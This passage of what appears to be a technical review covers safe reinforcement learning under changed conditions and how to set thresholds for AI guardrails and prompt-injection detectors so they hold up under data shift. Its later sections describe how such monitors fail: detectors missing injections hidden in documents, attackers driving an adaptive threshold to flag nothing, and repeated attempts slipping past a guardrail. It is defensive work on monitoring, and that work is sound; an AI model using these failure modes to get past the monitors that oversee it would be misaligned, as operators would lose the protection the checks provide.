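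For the seven competent algorithms, time outside the range grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. If an agent's cost grew that much, a developer would have needed an internal limit of about 12 to 17 to keep it within a limit of 25. Low glucose, which is more dangerous in the short term, was much more common than high glucose in unseen patients. The rate of low-glucose events was 6% to 21%, depending on the algorithm and type of diabetes, compared with at most about 5% for high-glucose events.

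The size of the loss is less certain than it appears in the table. Kwon and colleagues also report results by type of diabetes, which are somewhat better for most algorithms. Averaging these gives losses of about 5 to 12 points. All seven algorithms still miss both criteria on average, though CPO's time in range is just short of 80%. Five of the 21 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type meet both criteria.

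Algorithms that did better on the training patient also tended to do better on unseen patients, but each extra point of time in range on the training patient corresponded to only about half a point on the others. On ImageNet, the equivalent figure was 1.1, which counted against overfitting. Overfitting to the training patient would produce a figure below one, but this result is weak evidence of it because there are only seven algorithms and the results varied widely between seeds.

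### How much depends on training with one patient

Kwon and colleagues chose to train the agent on a single patient because data on individual patients are scarce and because they wanted to prevent it from memorising a range of physiologies. But an agent trained on one patient cannot learn which patterns hold for others. A dose that suits one adult may be too high for another who is more sensitive to insulin.

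Cobbe and colleagues had already found this problem in video games in 2019. They trained agents on a limited set of levels and tested them on new ones. The agents did worse on the new levels, but the gap narrowed as they trained on more levels. Kwon and colleagues point out that research on generalisation has mainly measured reward, so it left open whether safety limits would transfer. If patients are like game levels in this respect, training on several should reduce the drop on new ones, perhaps by a lot.

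The testbed can't show how much of the loss comes from limited training data, since every policy trained on one patient. A better test would train policies on one, three and six patients from each cohort and compare them on the same four remaining patients. If the loss nearly disappeared with six, the amount of training data would be the main explanation. If most of it remained, the constrained algorithms themselves would be a more likely cause.

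The results also rest on fewer individuals than they seem to. The simulator derives its type 1 and type 2 patients from the same 30 virtual bodies, so the nine training patients are versions of one child, one adolescent and one adult. If that adult is unusual, all three adult cohorts are affected, and running more random seeds would not reveal it. The testbed is therefore good evidence that meeting a safety standard on one patient doesn't guarantee meeting it on another, but much weaker evidence about the loss to expect from an agent trained on a realistic range of patients.

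### A shield that forecasts blood glucose

To reduce the losses without retraining, Kwon and colleagues added a shield, which works as follows at each step:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield favours a rescue meal and penalises any insulin dose.
2. If glucose is between 60 and 80, it switches off its forecasts and relies on the policy, because small errors in this range caused repeated overcorrection.
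3. Otherwise, it pairs the policy's most probable insulin doses with every available meal size and forecasts glucose for each pair.
4. It penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold.

The penalty subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the action's log-probability. A penalty of 5 makes an action about 150 times less likely relative to the others, but doesn't rule it out.

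Write G for true glucose, Ĝ for the forecast and ε for the margin above the clinical limit of 70, here 10 mg/dL. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast is never more than ε too high. If the shield permits an action only when its forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, then with the same probability

$$G \;\ge\; \hat{G} - \varepsilon \;\ge\; (70 + \varepsilon) - \varepsilon \;=\; 70.$$

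The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the error bound. Kwon and colleagues set the margin at roughly twice the predictor's typical error, which was 4.4 mg/dL (root mean square) on held-out simulated data. If errors were normally distributed with mean zero, a forecast for a given moment would be more than 10 mg/dL too high only about 1% of the time. But the predictor did much worse on their unseen test set, even after adapting to each patient. The table shows its average absolute error in mg/dL.

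| Type of diabetes | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, with pump | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Type 2, with pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2, without pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

In five of the nine cohorts, the average error is larger than the margin. If errors are again assumed to be normally distributed, forecasts for a given moment would be too high by more than 10 between 16% and 40% of the time. The guarantee is even stricter, because it requires the bound to hold over the whole forecast. The margin therefore failed much as a detector threshold does when it is set on the wrong prompts.

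The shield still helped a great deal, presumably because even a rough forecast is enough to catch a badly wrong dose. In type 2 patients with pumps, it raised time in range by 14.2 points to 93% for PPO-Lag, and by 13.5 points to 95% for CPO. Across the seven competent algorithms, 15 of the 21 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type met both criteria with the shield, up from five without it.

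The gains were uneven. CUP's time in range didn't improve for type 1 patients, and PCPO's stayed below 50% everywhere. The shield mostly chooses among actions that are already likely under the policy, so it helps little when few of those actions are good. For type 2 patients without pumps, TRPO-Lag gained only 0.7 points, and glucose became more variable with TRPO-Lag, RCPO and PPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues attribute the added variability to rescue meals, which raise glucose suddenly but prevent dangerous lows.

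A simpler shield with fixed rules, similar to the safety features of commercial insulin pumps, often made things worse. For CPO on type 1 patients, it reduced low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8% but increased high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1% and raised the risk index. The forecasting shield reduced both kinds of event, to 5.5% and 0.2%. It took 30 to 40 times as long to run as the policy alone, though this matters less when the agent acts only once every five minutes.

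Those results are for patients who always follow the recommendations. When patients followed only half of them, two of the seven competent algorithms met both criteria with the shield, compared with four under full compliance. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Kwon and colleagues tuned and tested on the same results. For this experiment, they tried four penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest time in range.

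### New physics, changing traffic and more agents

Because the size of a shield's margin matters so much, one option is to adjust it to the predictor's recent errors. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) tested such a shield on simulated robots. The shield infers the current physics from recent movements and adjusts its margin so that only about 2% of prediction errors should exceed the margin.

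During training, gravity, mass, friction, damping and inertia varied between episodes, with values from 0.3 to 1.7. The tests used values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. All the agents had trained with a cost limit of zero. The six existing algorithms used for comparison received the true physical values, which the shield had to infer. Two of them, CPO and Saute, kept costs low under the new physics but lost reward. The other four were inconsistent. The shield, combined with a training method that discourages costly actions, kept costs low and earned a competitive reward on all four tasks.

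Agents can therefore stay safe under new dynamics simply by doing less, and a study that reported only cost would rank CPO and Saute among the successes. The shield avoided this trade-off, but its guarantee is modest. If δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta + \bar{\varepsilon}\,(1-\delta),$$

where ε̄ can be zero if the agent always has a safe action available. With δ at 2%, this permits 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000 even in the best case, not far below the usual Safety Gym limit of 25. The bound also assumes that the 2% figure still holds under the new physics, and the adaptive margin makes this more plausible but not certain.

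Conditions may also keep changing while the agent is in use. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) simulates a car merging into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness switch at random. Its method forecasts how far conditions will shift, and makes the car more cautious if the forecast exceeds the shifts from which the agent has recovered in the past. This mainly reduced violations in the short periods around each change, which an average over a whole drive could hide. However, the simulated traffic changed much faster than real traffic does. It had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so each set of conditions lasted only two steps on average.

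In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained to run under disturbed dynamics stayed within its limit on the highest cost when the disturbance changed. This is encouraging, but the disturbance was weaker in the test (strength 1.5) than in training (2.0). Training in harsh conditions and deploying in milder ones is a sensible way to build in a margin, though the result doesn't show whether the agent would stay within its limit at 2.5.

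The strongest results for new conditions come from a controller that does not learn its safety behavior. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained groups of three simulated robots with three to six obstacles, then tested them with up to 21 agents or obstacles in the same space. As the number of agents grew, the learned methods used for comparison collided more often, while Guo and colleagues' system stayed almost perfectly safe.

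In their system, a learned planner chooses each robot's next destination and a fixed formula adjusts its movement to avoid collisions. The formula requires the distance to every nearby object to be at least

$$r + d_0 + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where r is the safe radius, d₀ a small buffer, v the closing speed and a the available braking. It applies in the same way to any nearby object, however many there are, so extra robots don't make it wrong. Without the learned planner, the formula kept 97% to nearly 100% of robots safe in six environments, compared with 32% to 74% for a simple controller that drove straight to the goal. The planner's main contribution was to help more robots reach their goals, with gains of more than 35 points in three of the environments.

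This approach moves the risk from the training data to the physical model. If a robot's real braking were half the assumed value, its stopping distance would double and the formula would let it get too close. Guo and colleagues changed the number of objects but not the physics, so their tests don't cover this kind of error. The approach also suits collision avoidance better than tasks that require contact, such as moving objects.

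These studies use different tasks, limits and kinds of shift, so their results can't be ranked against each other. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark of methods for coping with changed conditions, could help because it keeps the cost limit in place when it changes the environment.

### From simulation to real robots

Developers often train robots in simulation because mistakes there are harmless, but no simulator matches reality exactly. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derived a bound on how much the mismatch can matter. In simplified form,

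$$C_{\text{real}} \;\le\; C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\, D.$$

C is the expected cost. D is the distance between the simulator's next state and the real one, averaged over the situations the policy encounters. L measures how strongly future cost depends on the current state, and the discount factor γ gives later costs less weight. With γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even a small error at each step can require a large margin.

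The usual remedy is domain randomization, in which the agent trains on many versions of the simulator with different physical properties. This provides the variety that the single-patient diabetes agents lacked, but the limit applies to the average cost over all versions. If a policy has a cost of 20 in nine versions and 70 in the tenth, the average is 25, which meets the limit. A real robot that resembles the tenth version would have almost three times the permitted cost.

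Tests by As and colleagues used a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. Policies trained with domain randomization, which varies the simulator's conditions, met their safety limits in simulation but broke them by a wide margin on both real machines. Varied training data therefore don't guarantee a safe transfer. This suggests that training the diabetes agents on more patients might not have solved their problem either.

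SPiDR, the method they propose, keeps domain randomization but makes the training cost pessimistic. At each step, several versions of the simulator predict the next state from the same action. Write v(s, a) for the variance of these predictions in state s after action a. The agent then trains on the cost

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a),$$

where λ is now a fixed weight that the developer chooses. The agent learns to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree, such as those where a legged robot is about to stumble. The resulting margin is large where the simulators are unreliable and small elsewhere, unlike the uniform margin from a stricter limit.

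SPiDR met the limit on both real machines. On the race car, it also performed the task better than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods had similar rewards. SPiDR completed every trial there without falling, whereas RAMU, another method designed for changed dynamics, followed its commands in only 12% of trials with its default settings. Each policy had only five trials on the car and ten on the Go1, so the tests could easily have missed rare failures.

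The theory requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the true mismatch, which nobody can calculate without data from the real machine. Disagreement between simulators is a substitute, but it could fail if all the simulators share a mistake, because their predictions would then match and still be wrong. In one simulated race-car test, the training simulator left out some effects present in the test environment, and SPiDR was the only method that met the limit. This result is encouraging, but a developer still has to choose λ before seeing how the real robot behaves.

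## How can a threshold be set to survive a change of data?

The surest way to keep false alarms under a limit is to set the threshold on a sample of the traffic the detector will receive. Operators who can't get such a sample can choose a threshold that stays under the limit on several kinds of traffic, reweight old data, or keep correcting the threshold after deployment. These alternatives need either assumptions about how the data changed or a steady supply of labels. Moving the threshold can't help if the detector no longer scores harmful inputs above harmless ones, though adding a second, stronger classifier sometimes can.

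### Calibrating on the traffic the detector will meet

The operator takes a random sample of recent traffic, sets the threshold on one part and measures the error rates on the rest. If future traffic resembles the sample, the only remaining uncertainty comes from the sample's size, and the operator can allow for that by setting the threshold at a more conservative rank among the sample's scores.

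*SpecGuard* (2026) illustrates why recalibrating a threshold often works. It detects backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, by measuring how often a large model accepts words proposed by a smaller one. The normal acceptance rate is higher for structured tasks than for summarisation, so a threshold set on one can be badly wrong for the other. But in all four domains tested, the average rate for triggered prompts was far below the normal range. The paper concludes that the acceptance rate remains a useful signal when the data changes and only the threshold becomes wrong, so it recommends recalibrating the threshold for each dataset instead of training a new detector.

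A false-alarm limit doesn't even require labels. Suppose the operator sets the threshold so that a share α of unlabelled traffic scores above it, and a share π of that traffic is harmful. With recall r and false-positive rate f, α = πr + (1 − π)f, so

$$f = \frac{\alpha - \pi r}{1-\pi} \le \alpha \quad \text{whenever } r \ge \alpha.$$

Sampling error aside, the threshold therefore meets the limit as long as the detector flags harmful inputs at least as often as it flags inputs in general. However, it lowers recall somewhat. If 4% of the sample were attacks, the detector in the first section's worked example would get a threshold of about 2.1 instead of 1.645, and its recall would fall from 91% to 82%. The loss is small when attacks are rare.

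Recalibration can also reveal that a detector is useless for some traffic. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors with thresholds from several sources, then with a threshold retuned on each target's own harmless inputs to a 1% false-positive rate. ProtectAI v2 scored harmless documents so high that its retuned threshold had to be the maximum possible score, and it missed at least 98% of the attacks hidden in documents. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 model missed 68% of one set of hidden attacks at the retuned threshold, and between 22% and 100% with thresholds from individual sources. The threshold that missed only 22% caught more attacks than the retuned one, so it must also have flagged more than 1% of harmless inputs.

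The operator needs separate data for choosing the threshold and for reporting its false-positive rate, because the threshold is chosen to make the rate on the calibration set roughly equal the limit. With 1,000 fresh harmless prompts and a true rate of 5%, the measured rate will usually be within 1.4 percentage points of the true one. If the operator dislikes the result and moves the threshold, those prompts become calibration data, and the operator needs new ones to report an unbiased rate.

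### Allowing for the hardest of several sources

An operator who doesn't know what the traffic will look like may still have harmless data from several sources. The worst-source method finds a separate threshold for each source that meets the false-positive limit, then uses the highest. In the worked example, suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0 in one source and 0.5 in another. The thresholds for a 5% limit are 1.645 and 2.145, so the operator uses 2.145. The higher threshold lowers recall from 91% to 80%, and the false-positive rate on the easier source is 1.6%.

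Pooling the two sources in equal parts gives a threshold of about 1.95 and a recall of 85%. The false-positive rate is within the 5% limit on the pooled data but is 7.4% on the harder source, so an operator whose traffic came mostly from that source would exceed the limit. The worst-source threshold stays within the limit for any mixture of the two, because a mixture's false-positive rate is a weighted average of the sources' rates.

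The worst-source threshold, the highest that any existing source requires, protects better against a new source when the operator has more sources. If the new source is like a random draw from the same population as the k existing ones, each of the k + 1 is equally likely to require the highest threshold. The new source therefore requires a higher threshold than the one already set with probability 1/(k + 1), ignoring sampling error within sources. That probability is 20% with four sources and 5% with 19. Few guardrail studies have 19 sources of harmless prompts.

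Small samples also raise the worst-source threshold. If ten sources were identical and each supplied 200 prompts, chance alone would raise the highest threshold from 1.645 to about 1.87 and reduce recall by about four points. A single unusual or mislabelled source can reduce recall far more. If an operator included the documents that ProtectAI v2 scored so highly, the worst-source threshold would disable the detector for all traffic.

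Separate thresholds avoid this problem when the operator can tell where an input comes from. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) studied checks on the tool calls of AI agents and set different thresholds for different roles in a call. These transferred to unseen sets of tools more reliably than a single threshold did. According to the paper, the formal guarantee didn't extend to the new tools, so the good results there are only empirical.

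### Conformal risk control and Learn then Test

Conformal methods use calibration data to provide a guarantee without assuming any particular distribution of scores. However, they assume that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, and a change of data breaks that assumption.

The basic method for detectors comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). It works for any loss that can only fall as the operator makes the threshold more conservative. For false alarms, the loss is 1 if the detector flags a harmless input and 0 otherwise. With n harmless examples, the method uses the lowest threshold λ for which

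$$\frac{(\text{number of examples scoring above } \lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 counts the next input as if it were a false alarm. With 200 prompts and a 5% limit, at most nine may score above the threshold, so the threshold is the tenth-largest score, as in the earlier rule. The false-positive rate, averaged over possible calibration sets, is then at most 5%.

The same formula can limit missed attacks or a loss between 0 and 1. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the average share of each intestinal polyp that an image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, with 1,000 calibration images each, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The guarantee held on average, but many individual splits exceeded the limit.

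Losses that can rise and fall as the threshold moves aren't covered. The weighted error that Kramár and colleagues minimised is an example, because a higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles such cases with hypothesis tests:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, test the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds the limit.
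3. Correct for the number of tests, so that the chance of even one wrong rejection is at most δ.
4. Use any threshold for which the test rejected the hypothesis.

With probability 1 − δ, every threshold that passes is within the limit. The operator can therefore use the same data to choose the passing threshold with the best recall and keep the guarantee. If no threshold passes, the method returns nothing, which is more useful than returning a threshold that only looks acceptable.

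The choice of test matters a lot. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simple p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality, where R̂ is the measured error rate:

$$p = e^{-2n(\alpha - \hat R)^2} \quad \text{for } \hat R < \alpha.$$

It is valid for any loss between 0 and 1, but it is stricter than necessary for false alarms, which an exact binomial test can handle. The table shows how many of 1,000 harmless examples may score above the threshold with a 5% limit and δ = 5%. The recall figures are for the worked example.

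| Method | Examples allowed above the threshold | Typical recall |
|---|---|---|
| Learn then Test, Hoeffding, thresholds tested in order | 11 | 77% |
| Learn then Test, exact test, corrected for 100 candidates | 28 | 87% |
| Learn then Test, exact test, thresholds tested in order | 38 | 89% |
| Conformal risk control (guarantee on average only) | 49 | 91% |

Testing candidate thresholds in order, from the highest down, and stopping at the first failure removes the need to correct for the number of candidates. With the exact test, this gives the same threshold as the Neyman-Pearson procedure. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee for safety monitors and suggests the high-probability one when a single violation would cause serious harm and there is enough calibration data.

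The correction for many candidates is useful when the candidates have no natural order. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) studies guardrails made by giving written instructions to a general-purpose language model. Such a guardrail may have no score to threshold, so the developer instead searches for instructions that let through as many harmless inputs as possible, with a missed-attack rate certified to be below the limit.

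None of these guarantees holds under an unmeasured change of data. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), conformal risk control exceeded its 5% risk target in all ten runs on two altered streams of maths problems, with average risks of 5.4% and 14.6%. Learn then Test exceeded its 20% target in all ten runs on reordered medical questions.

If the size of the shift is known, we can bound the change in the false-positive rate. For a fixed threshold, the rates on two kinds of traffic can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. But the bound is loose. When harmless scores rise by half a standard deviation, the distance is 0.197, so the bound allows a rate of almost 25%, while the actual rate is 12.6%.

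### Reweighting old data to resemble new traffic

An operator may have plenty of labelled data from old traffic but only unlabelled data from new traffic. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to correct the threshold in this case. Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its label doesn't. For example, some prompts become more common, but any given prompt is as likely to be harmful as before.

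Each calibration example x gets a weight w(x), the density ratio, which is its probability in the new traffic divided by its probability in the old. For a new input x and harmless calibration examples xᵢ with scores sᵢ, the method uses the lowest threshold λ for which

$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i > \lambda\} + w(x)}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha.$$

This is a weighted quantile of the old scores, and it equals the previous formula when the weights are equal. The operator estimates the weights by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p̂ of being new, the input's weight is proportional to p̂/(1 − p̂).

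Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. Their prediction intervals had a target coverage of 90% and achieved 90.2% on unshifted data. Coverage fell to 82.2% under an artificial shift and returned to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Estimating the weights was fairly easy because the data had only five input variables and the researchers had created the shift with a simple formula.

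Weighting makes the threshold less precise, because a few examples with large weights dominate it. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose 180 of 200 calibration prompts are ordinary chat and 20 concern security, but half of the new traffic concerns security. Reweighting the calibration prompts to match gives each chat prompt a weight of 0.56 and each security prompt a weight of 5, which reduces the effective sample size to 72. The effective sample size falls quickly when the data differ in many respects. If new inputs differ from old ones by half a standard deviation in each of ten independent features, 200 examples have an effective sample size of about 16. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves that part of this loss is intrinsic to the shift, so a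 better method can't remove that part.

Weighting is hard to apply to guardrails. When old and new prompts are as easy to tell apart as the datasets in Fomin's benchmark, most old examples get weights near zero. If the new traffic contains a kind of prompt that is absent from the old data, there are no old examples of it to reweight. The method also fails if the labels change meaning, for instance because the operator adopts a stricter policy.

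If the only goal is to limit false alarms, setting the threshold directly on the unlabelled new traffic is simpler than weighting. Weighting is more useful for limiting missed attacks, because it carries the old labels over to the new mix of prompts.

### Correcting the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference gives up on describing the shift and reacts to errors as they occur. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update a working limit αₜ after each prediction. Applied to false alarms, the threshold at step t is the score that a share αₜ of recent harmless inputs exceed, and the update is

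$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where errₜ is 1 if the detector flagged the latest harmless input and 0 if it didn't. With a 5% limit and a step size γ of 0.005, a false alarm lowers the working limit by 0.00475, and a correct pass raises it by 0.00025. The two balance when there are 19 passes for each false alarm, which is a rate of 5%.

Because the working limit can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, the sum of all its changes is bounded. If the working limit starts at α, and α is below one half, the false-positive rate f_T over the first T harmless inputs therefore satisfies

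$$|f_T - \alpha| \le \frac{1 - \alpha + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With the same settings, the average false-positive rate is guaranteed to be within 1.9 points of the limit after 10,000 inputs and within 0.2 points after 100,000, whatever the data. Gibbs and Candès applied the method to forecasts of stock volatility. It stayed close to the target for all 12 stocks they examined, while a fixed rule missed badly for some, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis.

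The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the false-alarm rate can still exceed the limit for a while. It also doesn't cover recall. If harmless inputs keep triggering false alarms, the working limit falls to zero and the detector stops flagging anything. It then meets the false-alarm limit but stops no attacks. Attackers could try to cause this by submitting harmless inputs that the detector tends to flag.

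The method also needs a label after each prediction. This is almost practical for limiting false alarms, because operators only have to review flagged inputs and can treat the rest as harmless when attacks are rare. Limiting missed attacks would require labels for the inputs the detector let through, which usually nobody reviews.

Labels may also arrive late. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) show that a delay of τ steps splits the updates into τ separate sequences, each of which updates only once every τ steps. The worst-case bound therefore grows roughly in proportion to the delay. With a delay of 100 inputs, the bound guarantees only that the average over 100,000 inputs is within about 19 points of the limit.

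The effect of a delay depends on how quickly conditions change. In simulations where errors faded steadily from one step to the next, El Halabi and Brandt found that performance depended strongly on the ratio of the delay to the time over which past errors stayed informative. The ratio was a weaker guide to performance under other kinds of change. A week's delay in labelling might do little harm if users' habits change over months, but could make the updates useless against an attack campaign that lasts two days.

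Late labels also cause overshooting, because the detector makes many decisions before an update's effect is visible. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) limits this by capping the step size at 0.5 divided by a delay parameter. The cap is a heuristic, and smaller steps also slow adaptation.

Tests on language models suggest that adaptation works better for gradual than sudden change. Kotte (2026, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*) tuned the confidence a model needs before answering, to keep its error rate within a target. Under gradual change, the adaptive method reduced violations of the target from 60% to 4% in one test. When Kotte moved thresholds to a different dataset, a fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 cases, and so did the adaptive method at all seven step sizes tried. These cases were difficult because the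 models' overall error rates on the new data were above the target.

### Monitoring for drift and recalibrating

An alternative that takes less work is to leave the threshold alone until the traffic changes. A drift monitor compares recent inputs with a reference sample and alerts the operator to recalibrate if they differ too much. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* proposes estimating the total variation distance from recent scores and recalibrating when it approaches the distance at which the old threshold exceeded its limit in tests.

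But the monitor's own threshold can also be wrong. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five common monitors for 30 simulated days on census data that did not change. The population stability index (PSI), which compares histograms, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on only 1.6 days on average with batches of 200. Sampling noise explains much of this. With ten equal bins and a batch of n records, noise alone gives an average PSI of about 9/n. For 50 records that is 0.18, almost at the customary alarm level of 0.2.

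The other monitors raised few false alarms, but some missed real changes. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all variables together, almost never detected the shifts Singh introduced in one variable, people's ages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one variable at a time, had the best balance between detecting drift and avoiding false alarms, and detected up to 90% of the days with drift. Singh reports that a correction for testing many variables substantially reduced false alarms, but the published counts are identical with and without it. The study used one dataset and one kind of shift, so its ranking of monitors may not apply to guardrails.

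Even a test that works as intended raises false alarms if it runs often enough. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days if the days are independent. The rate is harder to calculate when successive tests share data. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2022) describes a method for this case. It uses the reference data to simulate many streams without drift, then sets the alarm level at each step so that the chance of a false alarm, given none so far, stays constant. An operator could then choose the average false-alarm rate, such as one per year.

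This controls false alarms but doesn't show how large a shift has to be before it matters. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* that the reference data contain no examples of drift on which to tune the alarm. They fixed the alarm level in advance and tested it on 90,581 chest X-ray studies from a Boston hospital, covering the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. None of the 234 windows before the state of emergency triggered a false alarm, and 27 of the 479 later windows failed to trigger an alarm. The missed windows came just after the state of emergency began, when each 30-day window still contained mostly older images. The best level chosen in hindsight gave the same results.

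This is encouraging, but the pandemic was one very large event, and the windows overlapped almost completely. The alarm also went off when performance on some conditions hadn't fallen. For an enlarged heart, the diagnostic model's AUROC was in its normal range in 71% of windows without an alarm and 5% of windows with one. For a collapsed lung, the AUROC stayed in its normal range throughout, and for some conditions it improved. An alarm is therefore a reason to measure performance again, but it doesn't prove that the threshold has failed.

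*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tries to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones by requiring two signals before raising an alarm, one for a change in the data and one for harm. When nothing has changed, the combination can't raise more false alarms than either signal alone. The paper notes that no absolute limit on false alarms is possible once the data have shifted.

Monitoring overall traffic also barely detects a loss of recall when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and attackers find wording that lowers the worked example's recall from 91% to 64%. The share of all inputs flagged falls by less than 0.03 percentage points. Detecting this drop reliably would take about five million inputs, even if harmless traffic stayed the same. Operators therefore have to test recall directly, with fresh labelled attacks.

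Scheduled recalibration does not need an alarm, but if it uses unlabelled traffic, a wave of attacks raises the threshold just when the operator needs the detector most. A person should therefore review a sample of the highest-scoring inputs before a new threshold takes effect.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger classifier

A cascade makes the exact threshold less important. A detector that needs little compute passes inputs that score below one threshold and flags those that score above a second, higher one. A stronger classifier that needs more compute decides the cases in between.

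Suppose the thresholds in the worked example are 1 and 3, and that the stronger classifier catches 95% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless inputs.

| Inputs | False-positive rate, one threshold | False-positive rate, cascade | Recall, one threshold | Recall, cascade | Harmless inputs sent on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tuned | 5.0% | 0.4% | 91% | 95% | 16% |
| Harmless mean rises to 0.5 | 12.6% | 1.2% | 91% | 95% | 30% |
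| Harmful mean falls to 2 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 64% | 81% | 16% |

When harmless inputs become harder, the main effect is to double the stronger classifier's workload. An operator can see that increase immediately, while a rise in false alarms may go unnoticed. But the example is optimistic because it assumes that the stronger classifier's error rates don't change.

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. Sending about 8% of inputs to the language model gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. They also report that a cascade can beat the language model alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, and most of the settings they compared can't be ranked with confidence. Sending more inputs to the language model than in the best setting increased the error, because the probe was more reliable than the language model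 on cases where the probe's confidence was high.

How many cases the first detector must send on depends on its accuracy. If it is wrong on a share μ of all inputs and the operator wants an error rate of at most α on the cases it decides alone, a bound that Kotte uses requires it to send on at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

A detector that is wrong on 24% of inputs has to send at least 15.6% of them for a second opinion to bring its error rate on the rest down to 10%. That minimum is enough only if the detector would have got every one of those cases wrong. Shift in the data raises the detector's error rate, μ, so a cascade with a fixed limit on second opinions can become unable to meet its target.

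Cascades fail when the first detector is confidently wrong. In the table, attacks that score below 1 never reach the stronger classifier, and their share rises from 2% to 16% when the harmful mean falls to 2. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between guardrails' stated confidence and their accuracy. For every public guardrail tested, the average gap exceeded 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar input format, such as a log of an agent's actions. A cascade that relied on this confidence would pass some harmful inputs without a second check and send many easy cases to the stronger classifier.

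Retraining a small guardrail on the same safety cases written in several formats reduced the average gap by about 35 points on three unfamiliar benchmarks. Such training could make cascades safer, but operators should still send a random sample of confidently passed inputs to the stronger classifier. Otherwise they can't tell how often the first detector is confidently wrong.

### What no method guarantees

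No useful threshold can keep false alarms below a set limit under every possible change of data. If any input scores above the threshold, harmless traffic could in principle consist entirely of such inputs, and the false-positive rate would be 100%. Every guarantee in this section therefore assumes some limit on how the data can change. Adaptive conformal inference comes closest to avoiding such an assumption, but only because it learns from errors after they happen.

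People who adapt to the detector are a separate problem, because their inputs depend on the threshold. The paper on conformal risk control includes a version for adversarial inputs, but it protects only against alterations that the developer specifies in advance. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Even without adapting, an attacker benefits from trying repeatedly. If a guardrail catches 95% of attempts and attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. One person's attempts are not independent, so the true figure will differ, but limiting repeated attempts may matter more than slightly improving the threshold.

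### What an evaluation report should contain

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the realized false-positive rate on traffic like that in deployment and the recall for each family of attacks at a low false-positive rate, with AUROC as a supplement. They also recommend testing how much results vary with the stored reference examples and checking those examples for errors. To judge whether a threshold will transfer, a reader needs some further information:

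- The report should give the threshold, the rule that produced it, and the source, date and size of the calibration set. It should also say how many seeds, settings and thresholds the developer compared.
- Error rates should come from data that played no part in those choices. Counts should accompany percentages, since 1% could mean two false alarms or 2,000.
- False-positive rates should appear separately for each source of harmless inputs, including difficult ones and real traffic, with the threshold left fixed. An average over sources depends on their mix.
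- Recall should come from the same fixed threshold, with at least one type of attack that was absent from both training and calibration.
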